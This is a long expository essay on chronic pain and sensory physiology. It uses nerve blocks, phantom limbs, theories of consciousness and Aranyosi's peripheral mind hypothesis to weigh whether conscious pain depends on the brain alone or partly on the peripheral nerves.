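# Chronic pain, sensory overload and the peripheral nerves as evidence about the neural basis of conscious experience

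## Pain, nociception and the path from nerve to brain

The neural basis of a conscious experience is whatever in the nervous system the experience depends on. Many scientists and philosophers locate that basis in the brain alone. On this brain-centred account, brain activity determines what a person feels, and the nerves and the rest of the body affect what a person feels only by causing that activity. Chronic pain, which lasts for months or years, is a useful test of the account because it provides evidence both for and against it. In some patients, numbing a nerve ends a pain that doctors thought had become independent of the body. In others, the pain persists after its usual source has gone, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing foot. Sensory overload, in which ordinary levels of touch, sound or light cause distress or incapacity, raises the related question of where in the nervous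 system the problem arises.

The central nervous system consists of the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system, or periphery, consists of the nerves and nerve-cell clusters outside them. An afferent is a nerve fibre that carries signals from the body towards the spinal cord and brain, and a nociceptor is an afferent that responds to damaging or potentially damaging ("noxious") stimuli. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of such stimuli. It can occur without pain, and tracing the signals from a single injury helps show how.

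### From the skin to the spinal cord

When a spark from a campfire lands on a bare foot, it heats the branching tips of nociceptors in the skin. Heat above about 45°C opens channels in the membrane of these tips, as Dommett explains in *From physical injury to heartache*, and sodium and calcium ions flow in. This changes the voltage across the membrane locally, a change called a receptor potential. If the receptor potential is large enough to reach the threshold of a separate set of channels, the voltage-gated sodium channels, they open and set off an action potential, the all-or-nothing impulse that travels along a nerve fibre. Otherwise, it dies away. This conversion of a stimulus into an electrical signal is called transduction. *Advances in understanding nociception and neuropathic pain* describes the same sequence for acid, which opens a different channel at the start but the same kind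 of sodium channel at the end.

The spark also bursts some skin cells, which spill their contents, including potassium and hydrogen ions. The immune system adds histamine and other substances. Potassium excites the nociceptor directly, as does bradykinin, a small protein fragment that damaged tissue releases. Prostaglandins, which also come from damaged cells, make the nociceptor easier to excite, so the skin can stay tender after the spark has gone out.

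A single cell then carries the impulse up the leg. The nociceptor's cell body sits in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of nerve cell bodies beside the spinal cord. *Injury-Driven Structural and Molecular Modifications in Nociceptors* describes how the cell's fibre forks, with one branch running to the skin and the other to the dorsal horn, the rear part of the cord's grey matter, where the nociceptor first connects with another neuron. The ganglion is close to the cord but is part of the peripheral nervous system. This matters when interpreting nerve blocks, in which a doctor places local anaesthetic near a nerve, ganglion or nerve root to stop its impulses temporarily.

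### First and second pain

A person whose foot meets a spark often feels two pains, a sharp prick and then, roughly a second later, a burning that lingers. The gap arises because two kinds of nerve fibre carry the signals at different speeds. A-delta fibres have a thin coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds conduction, and C fibres have none. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, give typical speeds of about 15 metres per second for A-delta fibres and 1 metre per second for C fibres.

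An impulse's travel time is the distance divided by its speed. If the path from the top of the foot to the spinal cord is one metre, a reasonable round figure for an adult, an A-delta impulse covers it in 1/15 of a second, or about 67 milliseconds, and a C-fibre impulse takes 1,000 milliseconds. The slower signal should therefore arrive about 933 milliseconds after the faster one.

Jin and colleagues' recordings allow a check on this arithmetic. They aimed four-millisecond laser pulses at the feet of 95 volunteers and recorded the brain's electrical activity through 64 scalp electrodes. The earliest responses to the A-delta signal came 180 to 200 milliseconds after the pulse, and the earliest responses to the C-fibre signal came after 1,100 to 1,120 milliseconds, a gap of about 920 milliseconds. In another 107 volunteers, who received the pulses on the hand, the gap was only about 560 milliseconds,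 which at the same speeds implies a path of 60 centimetres, roughly the length of an arm. The match is closer than one would expect from such rough inputs, since the one-metre path is an assumption and the speeds vary a good deal between fibres. But a shorter gap for the hand than for the foot is what one would expect if most of the delay between the two pains arises in the peripheral nerve.

The table gives wider ranges of speed and the delay each implies over one metre. The figures for A-delta and C fibres come from *Injury-Driven Structural and Molecular Modifications in Nociceptors*. The figures for the heavily myelinated A-beta fibres, which mostly serve touch, come from *The functional and anatomical dissection of somatosensory subpopulations using mouse genetics*.

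| Fibre | Myelin | Speed (m/s) | Time over one metre | Usual sensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-beta | thick | 30–70 | 14–33 ms | touch |
| A-delta | thin | 5–35 | 29–200 ms | first pain: sharp, pricking |
| C | none | 0.5–2 | 500–2,000 ms | second pain: dull, burning |

Nerve fibres do not divide neatly into touch fibres and pain fibres. *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors* reports that some A-beta fibres in primate skin are nociceptors. *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization* gives evidence that such fibres contribute to pain in humans. When researchers preferentially blocked volunteers' A-beta fibres, the volunteers no longer pulled away reflexively from a painful mechanical stimulus and felt less pain from it. A rare individual who lacks these fibres altogether also did not pull away reflexively and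 felt less pain.

C fibres carry the signals for second pain, but exciting them alone may not be enough to produce it. In *"First pain" in humans*, brief heat stimuli that produced a C-fibre response in the brain, with no sign of A-delta activity, did not clearly hurt. Second pain probably requires many C-fibre impulses to add together in the spinal cord, over time and over an area of skin. This suggests that activity in pain-related fibres can reach the brain without causing pain, but the evidence is not conclusive because some C fibres respond to harmless warmth.

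### The spinal cord, the brain and the traffic between them

In the dorsal horn, the signal from the foot can take two routes. The shorter one produces the withdrawal reflex entirely within the spinal cord: the nociceptor excites a small connecting neuron, which excites a motor neuron, and the leg jerks away. The route to the brain begins with neurons that Dommett calls transmission cells, in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn (lamina I). Their fibres cross to the other side of the cord and run up to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, forming most of the spinothalamic tract. Because touch fibres do not cross until they reach the brainstem, an injury that severs only the left half of the cord abolishes touch on the left side of the body below the cut and pain on the right.

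The signals spread from the thalamus to several areas of cortex. Aydede and Güzeldere (2002), in *Some Foundational Problems in the Scientific Study of Pain*, distinguish a lateral pathway from a medial one. Researchers commonly link the lateral pathway, which leads to the somatosensory cortex, with a pain's location and intensity. They link the medial pathway, which leads to areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex, with how unpleasant the pain is. When Jin and colleagues applied laser pulses to the hand, they traced the earliest response to the primary somatosensory cortex on the opposite side of the brain, for both C fibres and A-delta fibres. Larger responses then came from the cingulate cortex and the region of the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain.

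Dommett states the standard view that conscious pain can occur only when the signal reaches the brain, which makes the brain necessary for pain. The brain-centred account includes the further claim that nothing outside the brain is part of the experience.

Signals also travel down from the brain to the spinal cord. The periaqueductal grey, a region of the brainstem, becomes active when the spinothalamic tract does, and stimulating it electrically powerfully relieves pain. It acts through two other brainstem structures, the locus coeruleus and the raphe nuclei, whose fibres run down to the dorsal horn and excite small neurons that inhibit the transmission cells. Distraction seems to relieve pain partly through the same circuits, and they probably help to explain why some soldiers and athletes do not notice an injury until the danger or the match is over. Other descending fibres strengthen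 the pain signal.

Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed in 1965 that the dorsal horn works as a gate. In their gate control theory, an inhibitory neuron in lamina II, the layer next to the transmission cells, inhibits those cells. Nociceptors excite the transmission cell and also inhibit the inhibitory neuron, which opens the gate. Touch fibres excite the inhibitory neuron, which closes the gate, so rubbing a banged elbow relieves the pain. Parts of the circuit were right, since many lamina II neurons do release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. But physiologists have found only excitatory connections from nociceptors, so the theory was apparently wrong that nociceptors directly inhibit the gate neuron. Its general idea still holds, which is that what the brain receives depends on the state of the spinal cord as well as on what the nociceptors send.

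### Why the official definition separates pain from nociception

The most widely used definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field. In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) describe how a task force spent two years rewriting the 1979 version. The new version defines pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, "associated with, or resembling that associated with," actual or possible damage to the body's tissues. The word "resembling" covers people who have pain without detectable damage. That wording replaced a clause about how the person describes the experience, which seemed to exclude infants, animals and anyone else who cannot speak.

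According to one of the six notes that accompany the definition, pain and nociception are different phenomena. Nociception can happen without pain, as with the soldier's unnoticed wound, and people report pain when no noxious stimulus is present. The distinction is also conceptual. A physiologist can record nociception from a nerve or a spinal cord, but the task force wanted to define pain from the side of the person who feels it. For the same reason, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Pain* (2025) objects to calling nociceptors "pain receptors".

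In the draft note published in 2019, the task force wrote that the experience of pain "cannot be reduced to activity in sensory pathways". In the final version, it wrote that pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". This replaced a claim about what pain is with a weaker claim about evidence, that a recording from a nociceptor is not enough to establish whether anyone is in pain. Aydede and Güzeldere had similarly read the older definition as compatible with pain being a state of the brain, without committing anyone to that view. The IASP's 2020 definition seems equally open, so citing it cannot settle the dispute over the brain-centred account.

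Some researchers think pain and nociception have been separated too sharply. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue that nociception is necessary but not sufficient for pain, and they cite a review that found no convincing case of pain without it. They would also widen the term to cover the activation of a "nociceptive apparatus" that includes parts of the immune system. A wider definition makes it easier to find nociception behind every pain, so the claim that it is necessary becomes somewhat less informative. Even if they are right, this would not show that pain needs the peripheral nerves, because nociception also takes place in the spinal cord and brain.

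### Chronic pain and its three types

Doctors usually call pain chronic once it has lasted more than three months, though the MSD Manual's *Overview of Pain* gives the threshold as three to six. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the question asked. The US National Health Interview Survey asks adults how often they had pain in the past three months and counts those who answer "most days" or "every day" as having chronic pain. In *Chronic Pain and High-impact Chronic Pain in U.S. Adults, 2023*, Lucas and Sohi (2024) report that 24.3% of adults had chronic pain in 2023, up from 20.4% in 2019, and that 8.5% had pain that frequently limited their life or work in 2023. In *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026) give the newest estimate, 20.8% for 2025. It is preliminary, but the survey's preliminary and final figures have usually differed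 very little.

The systematic review *Chronic pain in European adult populations* (2024) found estimates from 12% to 48% for the share of adults with chronic pain at a given time. Differences in definition may explain much of this range. *The prevalence of chronic pain and its impact* reports that, in a single Japanese population, prevalence was 48.1% when the only criterion was three months' duration, and 14.1% when the pain also had to reach the middle of an intensity scale.

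The IASP sorts pain into three types by presumed mechanism. Nociceptive pain arises when actual or threatened damage to tissue other than the nervous system activates nociceptors, as in an arthritic knee. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the sensory nervous system. The lesion may be peripheral, as when diabetes damages the nerves of the feet, or in the brain. After a stroke in the thalamus, some people feel burning or crushing pain when anything touches a patch of healthy skin.

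Nociplastic pain, the newest type, is pain from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease that would explain it. Fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain and tenderness, is the usual example. IASP members voted for the name over "algopathic" and "nocipathic". Häuser and Kosek (2026), in *Dolor nociplástico*, warn against using the term for any pain of unknown origin or as a synonym for central sensitisation, a mechanism in the spinal cord and brain. A patient can have more than one type of pain, and clinicians have no agreed test for telling which type a given pain is.

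### How signals arise or grow without a matching stimulus

In the campfire example, impulses begin in the skin because something hot has touched it. Three changes can break this link between stimulus and signal. Most of the cellular evidence below comes from rodents, whose nociceptors only broadly resemble human ones. *Peripheral Voltage-Gated Cation Channels in Neuropathic Pain* reports, for example, that the gene for one sodium channel is only 75% identical in mice and humans.

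In ectopic firing, impulses start somewhere other than the fibre's normal ending, with no stimulus at that ending. After a nerve injury, sodium channels can accumulate at the damaged end of a fibre or in the membrane of its cell body in the dorsal root ganglion, while potassium channels, which normally steady the voltage, become fewer. The voltage then fluctuates, and some upward swings reach the threshold for an impulse. The impulse enters the dorsal horn along the usual branch, and the person may feel pain in the foot although nothing has happened to it.

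Peripheral sensitisation is a lowered threshold or a stronger response in the nociceptor itself. Prostaglandins and other inflammatory substances bind to receptors on the nerve ending and switch on enzymes inside it. These enzymes attach phosphate groups to heat-sensitive channels and sodium channels, which then open more readily. A warm shower on sunburnt skin then excites fibres that normally respond only to burning heat. Some C fibres that do not normally respond to mechanical stimuli also start to do so. *Skin innervation and its in vitro modeling* reports that these fibres make up 24% of the C fibres in human skin and play a central role in chronic pain.

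Central sensitisation is an increase in the responsiveness of pain-related neurons in the spinal cord or brain. These neurons may respond more even when the nociceptor sends the same impulses as before. Wind-up, a related but short-lived effect, shows how this can begin. When volleys of C-fibre impulses reach a dorsal horn neuron at least once every couple of seconds, each one causes a slow depolarisation (a shift of voltage towards the firing threshold) that has not faded when the next arrives, so the shifts add up. At rest, magnesium ions block the neuron's NMDA receptors, channels that the transmitter glutamate opens. The accumulated depolarisation drives the magnesium out, so each identical volley lets in more current and produces more firing than the one before. Wind-up fades soon after the volleys stop.

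Central sensitisation lasts longer. Calcium that enters through the unblocked receptors activates enzymes inside the neuron, and these strengthen its excitatory connections. Inhibition from neighbouring neurons may also weaken. The neuron can then respond to weaker inputs and to a larger area of skin, and sometimes to touch fibres that could not previously activate it, so that a light stroke hurts. Physiologists call pain from a normally painless stimulus allodynia, and unusually strong pain from a painful one hyperalgesia. Changes in either the nociceptor or the spinal cord can produce both, so the symptoms alone do not show where the change is.

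Peripheral activity can cause central sensitisation. In the mouse experiments in *Central role for fast nociceptors*, prolonged activation of fast nociceptors was enough to produce it. Evidence from patients is mixed on whether it can then persist for years without further input from the nerves.

The spinal cord belongs to the central nervous system but is not part of the brain. A patient with an over-responsive dorsal horn and a patient with a stroke in the thalamus both have a central abnormality, but only the stroke patient's is in the brain. The brain-centred account treats the dorsal horn like a nerve in the leg, as a cause upstream of the experience. Evidence that a pain is central therefore does not show that it is independent of everything outside the skull.

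### Drivers, modulators and constituents

The claim that the periphery "plays a role" in chronic pain could mean several things. The periphery might be a driver, whose continuing activity keeps the experience going. It might be a modulator, which strengthens or weakens the experience without producing it. Or it might be a constituent, which is part of the experience itself and not only a cause of it.

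A violinist holding a long note illustrates each. The moving bow is a driver because the note stops when the player lifts the bow. A rubber mute on the bridge is a modulator because it softens the note but could never produce one. The vibration is a constituent because the note consists in it. A plucked string, by contrast, keeps sounding after the finger has left it, so the finger started the note without driving it. An old injury may likewise have started, without driving, a pain that has lasted for years.

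If anaesthetic around a nerve abolishes a chronic pain, and has not simply reached the brain through the blood, then the pain depended on impulses from that nerve at the time. The impulses were doing more than triggering the pain at the start. But the pain's disappearance alone cannot show whether they were driving the pain or were part of it. Similarly, a bowed note stops if the player lifts the bow, which drives the note, or clamps the string, whose vibration is a constituent of it.

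## The rival positions and what could decide between them

The brain-centred account and its rivals are both consistent with a damaged nerve having kept a pain going for thirty years. They differ on whether the nerve's activity could also be part of the pain. On the brain-centred account it could not, so two people with the same brain activity would feel the same thing, whatever their nerves were doing.

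### The case for the brain alone

In 2002 the philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson gave an argument for the account, which Aranyosi (2013) quotes and criticizes in *Toward a Well-Innervated Philosophy of Mind*. A hot pan affects what a person feels only by exciting nerve endings in the hand. The endings affect the feeling only by sending impulses along afferents, and the impulses affect it only by changing activity in the brain. If something else delivered the same impulses to the brain, the experience would be the same. Horgan and Tienson conclude that even a brain in a vat, a bodiless brain in a tank with a computer supplying its inputs, would have the same experience. John Searle had put the idea more bluntly in 1983, writing that each of us is already a brain in a vat, with the skull as the vat.

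The argument describes the causal chain correctly, but it assumes that the experience occurs at the end. A rival can accept every link and hold that the experience is spread across the last few. To strengthen the argument, a defender needs cases in which the experience occurs without the earlier links. Ronald Melzack thought phantom limbs were such cases.

Melzack helped devise the gate control theory but came to think that it didn't extend far enough into the brain. Some paraplegic people feel pain in parts of the body below a complete break in the spinal cord. A gate in the cord cannot explain this pain, because signals from below the break never get past it. In *Pain and the Neuromatrix in the Brain* (2001), Melzack drew four conclusions from phantom limbs. First, a phantom limb feels as real as an ordinary one, so the same brain processes probably underlie both, and they can run without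 input from the body. Second, phantoms have all the qualities of real limbs, including pain, so the patterns behind those qualities must originate in the brain, where stimuli "may trigger the patterns but do not produce them". Third, people feel their body as a single thing that is theirs, and he held that only central processes could produce this unity. Fourth, genes partly specify the brain network responsible, although experience modifies it.

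Melzack called this network the neuromatrix. It consists of loops between the thalamus and the cortex, and between the cortex and the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. As impulses circulate through the loops, the network's connections impose a characteristic pattern on them, the neurosignature. This pattern flows continuously to other brain areas, which Melzack named the sentient neural hub, where it becomes awareness. Signals from an injury modify the pattern, as do vision, expectation and stress hormones. The theory describes where the pattern behind a pain comes from, but Melzack did not explain how the hub turns impulses into awareness, and the theory leaves open why the pattern feels like anything.

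The phrase "in the absence of inputs" is the weak point, because amputation removes the nerve endings in the foot but leaves the cut fibres and their cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia, which can still fire. Melzack's own work also allows for this peripheral input. *From the gate to the neuromatrix* (Melzack, 1999) describes an earlier model in which cells anywhere from the dorsal horn to the cortex begin to fire in abnormal bursts after losing their normal input. In this model, almost any small input to these overactive cells, including one from injured tissue nearby, can set off prolonged firing and severe pain. If that model is right, pain that involves a central abnormality might still stop when a doctor blocks a nerve.

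Clinicians know a simpler version of the idea. Moseley (2003), in *A pain neuromatrix approach to patients with chronic pain*, states as a first principle that pain is "an output of the brain", produced when the brain concludes that tissue is in danger and action is needed. Moseley compares this to sitting in a stationary train as the next one pulls out, when the sight can make a passenger feel movement and brace for it without a matching signal from the balance organs. On this proposal, the connections of the neuromatrix have strengthened in chronic pain, so less input sets it off. Treatment therefore includes teaching patients enough physiology to make their pain less threatening. Moseley warned that some of the assumptions still needed testing. *Flashback Fridays* (Cocks, 2014), which presents the idea for teaching, is more confident. It calls the idea of pain as an input "biologically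 bankrupt" and describes injured fibres as sending danger signals rather than pain signals.

Moseley later withdrew part of the claim. Thacker and Moseley (2012), in *First-person neuroscience and the understanding of pain*, call "the brain produces pain" a mereological fallacy, the mistake of attributing to a part something that belongs only to the whole. They argue that the whole person is in pain, and admit that one or both of them had oversimplified by making pain a property of the brain. This is a fair correction to the wording, but it does not refute the brain-centred account. A person, not a brain, remembers a phone number, yet the remembering might depend on nothing outside the brain, and the same could be true of being in pain.

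Hardcastle (2024), in *Entangled brains and the experience of pains*, defends a brain-based view against philosophers who doubt that pain has any consistent signature in the brain. Hardcastle argues that the signature is a moving pattern, like a whirlpool, that no single region contains. In one of the supporting experiments, researchers varied the strength and duration of painful heat. A slow wave from the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, below one cycle per second, became coupled to a change in faster rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, and the length of the coupling tracked the length of the pain. This is good evidence that this brain activity accompanies felt pain. But the researchers recorded from the scalp, where electrodes do not pick up firing in the nerves of the heated skin, so their results do not show whether brain activity tracks the pain better than peripheral activity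 does.

### What theories of consciousness imply about nerves

Each of the leading scientific theories of consciousness has implications for pain and the peripheral nerves, though none is a theory of pain and their proponents seldom discuss these nerves.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed into a theory of the brain, holds that many signals compete and one wins. Neurons with long-range connections, many of them in frontal and parietal cortex, then broadcast the winning signal to the systems for memory, speech and decision, and this broadcast makes it conscious. On this theory, impulses in a C fibre can only provide one of the competing signals. If that signal loses, as when a soldier doesn't notice a wound, the person feels nothing. In an online discussion of his book, Aranyosi accepted that the theory conflicts with his own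 view if the broadcast stays inside the brain. He suggested a version in which the broadcast also reaches the nerves. But the brain's known descending signals only strengthen or weaken signals in the dorsal horn, which is much less than passing on the workspace's contents.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first volley of signals up through the sensory areas is unconscious, and that experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the two continue to interact. An impulse on its way from the foot belongs to the first volley. The theory concerns loops within the sensory cortex, though a literal reading of "recurrent" could include the spinal cord, which receives descending fibres from the brain. The evidence for the theory comes mainly from vision.

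Integrated information theory gives the most exact reason for excluding afferents. Giulio Tononi, who introduced it, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it constrains its own past and future as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The theory measures this as phi (Φ). To calculate phi, a theorist divides the system into two parts, replaces one part's influence on the other with random noise, and works out how much information is lost. The theorist repeats this in both directions for every possible division, and phi is the smallest loss.

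A simplified example shows why one-way input fails this test. Suppose an afferent, A, and a brain cell, B, can each be on or off, and B copies whatever A did a moment earlier. Cutting A's influence on B destroys one bit of information, because B's next state is then equally likely to be on or off, while cutting B's influence on A destroys none, because B never affected A.

Φ(A and B, one-way) = min(1, 0) = 0

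If A also copied B, either cut would lose one bit, and phi would be min(1, 1) = 1. The theory's actual measure is more complicated, but it also gives zero for a one-way connection. Even if B were an entire brain, phi for the afferent and brain together would be zero, because the cut from brain to afferent would still lose no information. The brain still has its own phi. The afferent helps determine the brain's state but remains outside the conscious system.

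In real nerves, the brain does influence the periphery, because descending signals act on the endings of afferents in the dorsal horn and moving a limb changes what its afferents send. The enlarged system may therefore have some phi. The theory then needs a further rule, called exclusion: where systems overlap, only the one with the most phi is conscious. Defenders exclude the peripheral nerves because they expect the densely connected cortex to have more phi alone than with long, sparsely connected nerves attached. That expectation is reasonable given the wiring, but nobody has calculated either value. A system of *n* elements has 2ⁿ − 2 directed cuts of this kind, so 300 neurons already have more cuts than the observable universe has atoms.

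All three theories remain in dispute, and they conflict with one another. Their agreement about nerves is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests mostly on studies of people whose brain activity varied but whose nerves were intact. Such studies were unlikely to reveal a contribution from the periphery.

### Aranyosi's peripheral mind hypothesis

István Aranyosi developed the main philosophical alternative after a period of severe peripheral nerve disease. His peripheral mind hypothesis is that conscious states typical of sensory processes are "partly constituted by subprocesses occurring at the level of the PNS", the peripheral nervous system (quoted in *The Peripheral Mind*, Elpidorou's 2015 review of Aranyosi's book). On this view, the pain of a burned hand is the combined activity of large areas of the brain, the gate circuit in the spinal cord and the fibres in the arm. It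 is for physiologists to discover which fibres belong to which kind of pain. Aranyosi limits the hypothesis to states typical of sensory processes, so it excludes memory, reasoning, imagination and dreams.

The argument for counting the fibres as constituents starts from a touch illusion that Aristotle described. If a person crosses two fingers and places a pencil between the tips, it usually feels like two pencils. Aranyosi reports in the post *Aristotle's Illusion and The Peripheral Mind* that people who had kept their fingers crossed for six months could perceive correctly in either position. He infers that the illusion is caused by a lack of past experience, because the outer sides of two fingers have rarely touched one object at the same time. But the nerve endings firing at that moment also contribute to the illusion. Since the missing experience is the only cause, he argues, the firing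 must contribute as a constituent.

In another review, *The Peripheral Mind*, Madary (2014) rejects the assumption that an event has only one cause. Assaf Weksler, commenting on the post, made the objection more precise with the example of a thermostat. An engineer's wiring explains why a fall in temperature starts the furnace, but the fall in temperature is still one of the causes. Similarly, years of touch could shape how the nervous system responds, and the present touch could cause the illusion. Aranyosi called the objection excellent and said he did not yet have an answer that satisfied him. The argument therefore fails, although the hypothesis could still be true. Elsewhere, Aranyosi conceded that he had no argument for the hypothesis, but replied that his opponents had none for their assumption either. He recommended the hypothesis for the philosophical puzzles it would solve.

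Dreams count against the hypothesis, and Madary and Elpidorou both object that excluding them from it does not remove the problem. A sleeper can apparently see red with little or no help from the eyes. If this is the same kind of experience as seeing red when awake, the simplest explanation is that the central nervous system constitutes both experiences and the eyes only cause the waking one. Elpidorou adds that people who have lost some or all of their primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, still have visual dreams. If the experience can occur without that area, it is hard to see why it should need the retina. Aranyosi could reply that dreamt and waking red are different kinds of experience, but he would need a reason independent of the hypothesis.

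Madary also cites research on tool use. When a person uses a rake, cortical neurons that represent the hand begin to respond to the area around the rake's tip. This shows that the brain can revise its map of the body without any change in the nerves, but it is weaker evidence about pain, because people do not normally feel pain in the tools they use.

### What would refute the hypothesis

In the online discussion, one commenter asked Aranyosi what evidence could count against his hypothesis, and proposed a case of pain in someone whose relevant peripheral nerves no longer functioned. Aranyosi agreed that pain with no peripheral activity at all would refute the hypothesis, but he knew of no such case. Amputees are not an example, because their afferents still work above the cut. He said the decisive test would be to sever every afferent where it joins the spinal cord and see whether the person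 can still feel pain.

Elpidorou thinks existing patients come close enough. Some people feel pain in their legs after a complete break in the spinal cord, and some have pain after a stroke without any known peripheral activity. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that these people still have working afferents elsewhere in the body, and that there may be peripheral activity we don't know about. This answer is strained for leg pain. According to the hypothesis, pain in the foot consists partly of firing in the fibres that serve the foot, and after a complete break those fibres no longer have a neural route to the brain. A defender would have to say that fibres from the chest or arms had become part of a pain in the foot.

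An objection in the same discussion concerned magnetic and electrical stimulation of the brain. If a device can produce pain with no signal from any nerve, the nerves seem unnecessary. Aranyosi replied that such a device works only to the extent that it reproduces what the nerves would have done, so it replaces them and becomes part of what the pain consists in. His chapter applies this reasoning to the brain in a vat. Suppose the computer must give the brain the experience of a cat poking an oversensitive foot. Aranyosi argues that the computer would need to contain an artificial peripheral nervous system. To send the right impulses, it needs working equivalents of skin, damaged A-delta fibres and a spinal gate, and it must also respond when the brain sends a command to move the foot away.

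That may be true of an hour in the vat, when the brain is free to move its imaginary limbs as it likes, but it is not true of a two-second pain. The computer could produce one by replaying a recording of impulses from somebody else's nerves, without simulating skin or a spinal gate. Aranyosi could count the recording as a stand-in too, but that would change his hypothesis from the claim that nerves are part of pain to the claim that any source of suitable input is. Another commenter in the discussion said that this shift took the theory in a whole different direction. Stimulation experiments could no longer count against the theory, though pain that arises spontaneously in the brain, without input from a nerve or device, still could.

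### The word "pain" and the basis of experience

Some of the disagreement is about language. David Lewis imagined a man whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his thoughts to mathematics. Aranyosi calls this "mad pain" logically impossible, because nerves that respond to exercise should not be called "nociceptive". But if the man feels exactly what other people feel when they burn a hand, refusing to call it "pain" would neither change the feeling nor explain what it depends on.

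The philosopher Owesen's bodily theory is explicitly about what the word "pain" refers to in sentences such as "There is a pain in my foot". On this theory, a pain is an activation of nociceptors that causes an experience of pain, and it must be the last nociceptor activation in the causal chain. If someone reaches round to scratch an itchy back and knocks a book onto their toe, the firing in the back helped to cause the experience, but the pain is the firing in the toe. Nociceptor activity that causes no experience of pain is not pain. Owesen compares this with being a rock star, which depends on having fans, although the star is the musician and not the fans. The theory implies that a phantom pain is real but is in the stump, so the amputee is mistaken about its location. Referred pain, which a person feels away from its source, is likewise at the source.

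Owesen argues that the theory lets ordinary reports be literally true, whereas on the opposing view a pain in the foot is in the head. The theory also fits surveys by the philosopher Justin Sytsma, in which most participants placed pains in body parts, and most thought that conjoined twins who injured a shared foot could share one pain. Other surveys are less favourable to purely bodily views. Borg, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* (2021) that the everyday concept of pain is "polyeidic", meaning that people sometimes use it for a feeling and sometimes for a state of the body. They also suggest that if nerve activity must cause an experience before it counts as pain, the bodily view becomes a mental one. The rock-star comparison is a reasonable reply, since one thing can depend on another without being identical to it.

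Owesen's bodily theory of pains is compatible with a brain-centred account of pain experiences, because Owesen distinguishes the pain, which is in the foot, from the experience of it, which is plausibly in the brain. By Owesen's definition, a patient who feels pain because of a stroke, with no nociceptor activity contributing, has an experience of pain but no pain. The patient's suffering, and what it depends on, would be the same whether we called it pain or only an experience of pain. From here on, "pain" means the experience unless otherwise noted.

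### Embodied and enactive accounts

Other opponents of the brain-centred account think that Aranyosi's boundary is also too narrow. In *An Embodied Predictive Processing Theory of Pain Experience*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Thacker (2022) start from predictive processing, a family of theories on which perception and action both serve to reduce errors in the nervous system's predictions. They argue that the system doing this in pain extends across the body and includes the immune system, the hormonal system and the autonomic nerves that regulate the organs, all interacting continuously with the sensory pathways. They identify this combined system with the person's first-person perspective, so that the body is part of what has the experience as well as a source of information about itself. Thacker and Moseley had already argued that pain belongs to the whole person, and this theory supplies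 a mechanism.

Melzack describes how injured tissue releases immune molecules called cytokines, which enter the blood within about four minutes and travel to the brain. He counts them among the inputs to the neuromatrix, whereas Kiverstein and colleagues count the immune system as part of the system that generates the experience. Both sides can accept the same physiology, so continuous interaction between body and brain alone does not settle the disagreement. Critics of embodied theories have long complained that proponents show that the body affects the mind and then conclude that it is part of the mind. To answer this, Kiverstein and colleagues need a reason beyond the close interaction of the parts for drawing the boundary around the whole system.

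Enactive accounts treat pain as something a living person does in a situation, rather than as a signal or an internal picture of damage. Stilwell and Harman (2019), in *An enactive approach to pain*, reject both the idea that pain occurs in an immaterial mind and the idea that it is "in the brain". They describe pain as embodied, embedded in surroundings, enacted, emotive and extended. On such an account, when a person with back pain eyes a heavy suitcase, stiffens and looks for help, these responses are part of the pain rather than later reactions to it. *Enactive pain and its sociocultural embeddedness* extends the approach to culture, arguing that what a pain is about depends partly on the sufferer's social background.

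Coninx and Stilwell (2023), in *Chronic Pain, Enactivism, & the Challenges of Integration*, present their enactive theory as a repair to the biopsychosocial model, the standard clinical view that biological, psychological and social factors all contribute to pain. They object that the model is too vague about how these factors are related, and propose treating them as aspects of one process, in which a person deals with an environment. This may well help clinicians decide what to ask patients. The theory is harder to test, because a process that includes the whole person and their surroundings will change somehow under almost any intervention. It also gives the peripheral nerves no special status. If a patient's pain persisted after every afferent nerve fibre had stopped firing, Aranyosi's view would be refuted, but an enactivist could point out that the patient still had a body, a history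 and a situation.

### Testing for a constituent

Philosophers of science have tried to define the difference between a cause and a constituent in a way that experiments can test. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability, under which a part's activity is a constituent of what the whole does if changing either one changes the other. For example, stopping one chamber of the heart disrupts circulation, and when circulation speeds up during a run, that chamber beats faster. An ordinary cause usually works in only one direction. Revving a car's engine does not turn the key that started it.

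The first half of Craver's test is easy to apply to pain, by blocking the nerve and asking whether the pain changes. The second half requires changing the pain and looking for a change in the nerve. Heating the skin increases both, but it acts on the nerve first, so both would increase even if the nerve were only a cause of the pain. Distraction or hypnosis would work better because they act on the brain first. If they reduced a person's pain while the nociceptors in the skin fired exactly as before, the nerve would fail the test.

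Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the second half of Craver's test requires an intervention that no experimenter could make. Craver borrowed his standard for a good intervention from theories of causation, where an intervention on one thing must affect a second thing only by way of the first. But a pain cannot change unless at least one of its constituents also changes. Anything that changes the pain must therefore change a constituent too, and it does so directly, since a whole does not cause changes in its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it affects part and whole at once.

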